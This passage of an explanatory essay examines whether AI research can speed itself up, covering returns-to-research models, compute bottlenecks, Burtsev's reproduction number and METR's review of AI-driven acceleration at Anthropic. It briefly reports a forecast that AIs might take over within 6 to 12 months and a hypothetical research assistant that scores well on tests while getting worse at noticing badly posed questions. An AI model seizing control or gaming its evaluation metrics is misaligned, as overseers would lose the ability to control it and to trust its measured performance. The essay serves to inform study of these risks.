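Researchers could tell a delay from a lasting limit by giving each new generation of models the same kind of messy task, graded by similar experts, and checking whether the gap stays proportionate. The four-month case would be stronger if models kept improving on tasks nobody had specifically trained them for. If each gain required engineers to build a new training exercise, progress on messy work would depend on how fast people could find weaknesses and build exercises.

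It would also help to know whether more effort would reduce the weaknesses found in the Kirgis study. An agent that stops with half its budget unused may only need better training in how to use time. If agents used the whole budget, tried several new directions and still couldn't recognise a good answer, the problem would be deeper. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers. Each paper needs an expert on its question and days of grading, so evidence about messy work accumulates much more slowly than scores on tests that a program can mark.

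## Whether AI research is too messy to speed itself up

An AI that can't fix a tap or write a good research paper could still start an intelligence explosion if it were good enough at building better AI. So the objection from detail has to hold for AI research in particular. Three things could slow that research down, and people often run them together:

- *Overlooked detail*, such as a fault in a test that nobody notices until the training run is over.
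- *Scarce computing power*, when researchers have more ideas than chips to try them on.
- *Ideas growing harder to find*, because earlier researchers have used up the easy ones.

The sceptics' original argument was about overlooked detail. Running short of chips and easy ideas is a separate problem, which could affect even a laboratory that never overlooked anything.

### The comparison with mathematics

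Dwarkesh Patel, who changed his mind about AI's pace after the mathematical results of 2026, expects AI development to go the way of mathematics. The two subjects have a lot in common. Most of the work in both happens on computers, and much of AI engineering has a cheap check. If an agent rewrites the part of a program that multiplies large tables of numbers, it can confirm within seconds that the answers are the same and that the program runs faster. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found improvements of this kind that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

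Naam says AI can practise without limit and check its own results in formal mathematics and in parts of coding and computer science.

AI research as a whole fits this description less well because its checks can be slow and expensive. A proof stays correct once a computer has accepted it, but a training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or even harm it. The only sure way to find out is to train a large model.

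Someone also has to decide what "better" means, and this can go wrong, as with the program that scored tap repairs. For example, if a laboratory judges its next AI research assistant by how many test problems it solves, the assistant could become worse at noticing badly posed questions, and nobody would know until researchers had worked with it for a while.

*Research taste* is the ability to choose promising questions and recognise a real result. thezvi reports that many people now see it as the main thing holding AI back in research. The agents in the Kirgis study lacked it, and Naam's 15-minute horizon for OpenAI's agents suggests they need human help even with fairly small research tasks.

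Anthropic's figures show the same division of labour. According to Naam, the company reports that its models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of its research and development tasks but complete none autonomously. Anthropic also tests how well a model could substitute for its researchers. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on this test, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said outside evaluators had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

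The comparison with mathematics therefore works well for the engineering but poorly for deciding what to try and judging whether it worked. None of these figures shows how long AI will take to learn to make those decisions and judgments. If AI does learn, the speed of further progress depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### How r works

*Returns to research*, or *r*, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In a year, 200 people add twice as much to that total as 100 people do.

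In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and the amount it does grows in step with its efficiency. If the software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The time for each doubling then follows in three steps:

1. If *r* is 1.2, one doubling of efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 78% more work than the one before.
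2. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled.
3. So each doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long as the one before.

For any value of *r*, the factor is

2^(1/*r* − 1)

Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
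|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.7 months | 12 months | 16.2 months |
| Third doubling | 9.5 months | 12 months | 21.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7.6 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| Tenth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 174 months |
| All ten together | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |

At *r* = 1.2, ten doublings take more than six years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. This would be an intelligence explosion, since each doubling is shorter than the last, but not a fast takeoff. The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of progress also depends on how long the first doubling takes.

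### Forethought's estimate

The fullest attempt to quantify this process is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research group Forethought. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing power constant and assume that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons.

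Their formula contains a further number, *p*:

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Davidson and Houlden need *p* because twice as many researchers don't do twice as much useful research. Some repeat each other's work, and all share the same chips for experiments. Their median assumptions imply that *p* is 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 23%. The simple model above is the special case in which *p* is 1.

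| | Simple model (*p* = 1) | Forethought's median assumptions (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last, *r* = 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 0.97 times as long |
| Each doubling compared with the last, *r* = 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 1.09 times as long |

With the smaller *p*, progress speeds up more gently when *r* is above 1 and slows down more gently when *r* is below 1.

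The more important difference is in the first doubling. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation would make this 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about 11 days. If *r* and *p* then stayed constant, ten doublings, which would take two and a half years at the recent rate, would take a little over three months at *r* = 1.2 and just under six months at *r* = 0.7. So on these assumptions, software could improve a lot within months even if returns diminished from the start.

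The estimate of *r* itself begins with a measurement. In computer vision, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments:

- They doubled the figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets a company train a more capable model.
- They raised it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning.
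- They cut it to 3, because researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments each year.
- They cut it to 1.7, because researchers may have found some of their easy improvements only when larger computers became available.
- They cut it to 1.2, because returns will probably get worse over time, as they have in most fields.

Some evidence supports several of these adjustments, but they also rely heavily on judgement. If more efficient training did not improve capability, the first adjustment would disappear, the same chain would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

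Davidson and Houlden reflect this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1, in line with their estimate of about 60% that progress would accelerate. They also estimate a probability of about 60% that AI would make more than three years of overall progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it would make more than ten years of progress in one year. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers.

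Their model also puts a ceiling on software efficiency, since no program can get expert performance out of a pocket calculator. They estimate the ceiling at anywhere from a million to ten thousand trillion times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers, and *r* falls steadily as software approaches it. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten billion times the starting efficiency, *r* drops below 1 after software improves about fiftyfold. The accelerating phase could therefore be quite short, although progress would still be fast when it ended.

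In this model, *r* falls as ideas get harder to find, and scarce computing power lowers both *r* and *p*. Overlooked detail has no term of its own, but the measured 1.4 already includes the time human researchers lost to it, so the model does not ignore it. However, the model starts only when AI has replaced every researcher, including the ones with good taste. If AI learned to write research code in 2027 and to judge research in 2035, the model would not cover the eight years between them.

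### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs growth to accelerate for a long time, and that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence. He is doubtful partly because research tends to get harder. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

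This is a clear case of ideas growing harder to find, but it doesn't imply a low *r*. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of the research workforce. In the same forty years or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That gives an *r* of roughly 5, far above the level at which an explosion becomes possible. No explosion happened because the number of chip engineers didn't double each time the transistor count did, which fits what Naam wrote about Intel in 2014. If AI systems did the engineering, the workforce could grow as the chips improved. So the sceptic has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than the AI workforce.

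Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This is a better objection to the conclusions people draw from *r*, because *r* counts doublings of efficiency, and software that is a thousand times as efficient need not be a thousand times as intelligent. Davidson and Houlden assume only that each doubling will add as much ability as doublings have added in recent years. They relate this to takeoff by pointing out that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and three more to get to o3. They think AI that already matched top researchers would become significantly superhuman in many fields if it made another such jump in a year.

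### Whether thinking can replace chips

An AI workforce could grow enormously while the number of chips stayed the same. The shortage of chips might not matter much if researchers can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. But if each idea needs a large experiment, the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which is true from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing power. An elasticity of 2, for example, means that if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use 2% more computing per employee. Labour and computing can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarcer of the two holds back the work if it is below 1.

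They estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite results.

| How Whitfill and Wu measured research computing | Elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power used for research | 2.58 | Thinking can replace chips, so an explosion in software alone is possible |
| Number of experiments the company could run at nearly the size of its largest models | −0.10 | Thinking can't replace chips, so an explosion in software alone is very unlikely |

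A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both results come from the same events. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like replacing people with chips. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at nearly their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests their researchers couldn't do without them.

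If researchers can't do without these, Whitfill and Wu show that software alone could produce an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as the software improved. Human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The data can't settle the matter. The analysis has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of what each company used for training, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Applying that ratio to every company and year assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu say this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two results.

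Scarce computing power and overlooked details make each other worse. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. They can't do this when a fault appears only at full size. An AI that was better at spotting such faults early would need fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu exclude this possibility from their conclusions by assuming that AI is no better than people at learning from small experiments.

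### When a gain pays for the next one

An AI could do a great deal of useful research without setting off a chain reaction. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition for when one would start. He defines a reproduction number, like the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and release, and *σ* is how much harder the next improvement has become. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) independently derived a closely related threshold from economic elasticities.

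Suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but half of the gain is lost because the AI's work fails evaluation or doesn't fit into the next system. If the next improvement is also 2% harder to find, *R* is 0.5 × 3/2, or 0.75, and the gains fade. If better checking preserves 80% of the gain instead of half, *R* rises to 1.2. Overlooked details could therefore determine whether a chain reaction starts.

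The speed also depends on how long each generation takes, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. When that time is the main delay, gains grow by a factor of about *R* per generation. If *R* is 1.5, they slightly more than double in a year when a generation takes six months, and grow about 130-fold when it takes one month. In Burtsev's basic model, more money and chips speed up research but don't change *R*, so rapid progress doesn't prove that AI is driving its own progress.

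Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose two of them each have an *R* of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could keep the process going alone, but together they reach 1.1. This would be closer to the joint progress Hanson expected in 2008 than to one project getting far ahead of everyone else.

Naam (2026) estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure of strength works like Burtsev's *R*, then *R* is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Overlooked detail could then be the whole problem only if at least four-fifths of the potential gain is currently lost to it. Naam puts most weight on diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters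 have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Naam had to work from what the laboratories chose to publish. METR saw more, because Anthropic let it examine internal data from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the material: results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

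METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If both central figures are right, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

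This surprised some well-informed people. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued against Byrnes's sudden leap, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. The result counts against the view that AI research is too messy for AI to help much. It counts less against the claim that AI can't do the research alone, because Anthropic's researchers still used their models mainly as assistants. AI could also have doubled the pace by making half of the work almost instant and leaving the other half as slow as before.

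Lorica reports that estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores were analysed, and that including other laboratories' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

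METR's estimate relies on an index of tests whose answers are easy to check, and METR warns that these may exaggerate the real improvement. A sceptic like Reed would expect scores on clean tests to rise faster than ability at messy work. But METR also says the index might understate future progress if AI takes over more kinds of research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute (the computing power used to train its models) faster than before. The 80% is a much weaker claim, and at least two other things could explain part of the acceleration.

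A change in how developers build models may explain some of the acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented these models without help from AI. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they did a year later.

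The other is computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With the same chips, the laboratory would need about 3.5 times as much research labour to double its pace. Doubling both labour and computing would also be enough. Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the growth in computing is counted.

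The distinction matters because fast bootstrapping is supposed to need little new input from outside. An AI can write more code for itself, but somebody has to make and install the chips. If more than half of the acceleration came from extra computing and other causes, scarce computing power slows progress more than METR's figure suggests. However, Tadepalli's calculation relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the company has not published how it divided its chips.

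### What outsiders can't check

Much of METR's evidence is private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

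METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. The analysis of bottlenecks bears most directly on the sceptics' case, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted it. Infobae reports that METR changed its view of bottlenecks several times during the work and has no confidence in its conclusion. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the private evidence.

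Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it might have had a reason to exaggerate. But METR judged that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In a May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research carried very little risk.

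METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models and credits for running them. Its report is better evidence than a company's own account, but outsiders still have to take the most important parts on trust.

### The forecasts of late 2026

METR's report quickly changed some prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses "superhuman AI researcher" for a system that can take over AI research completely. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his forecast for such a system from about 2030 to 2027 after the report. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one that followed.

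According to thezvi, all of the group's forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. If both happened, the second would follow the first within months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told Patel that AIs might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. thezvi himself thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not.

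These forecasts partly repeat METR's evidence. The AI Futures Project said METR's report was the biggest reason it changed its forecast, and the group had to rely on the same redacted account as everyone else. Its median was never very firm if one report could move it by three years. thezvi makes the related criticism that people should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies described their own progress.

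The forecasters do more than extend a trend line, though. They recognise that people still have better ideas and research taste than AI, but they expect AI to catch up soon. They and the sceptics disagree most clearly about that expectation. An index of easily checked tests can't show whether AI is acquiring taste. Anthropic's score for how well AI can substitute for its researchers comes closer, and it rose by eight percentage points between Mythos Preview and the best model the company had tested by July.
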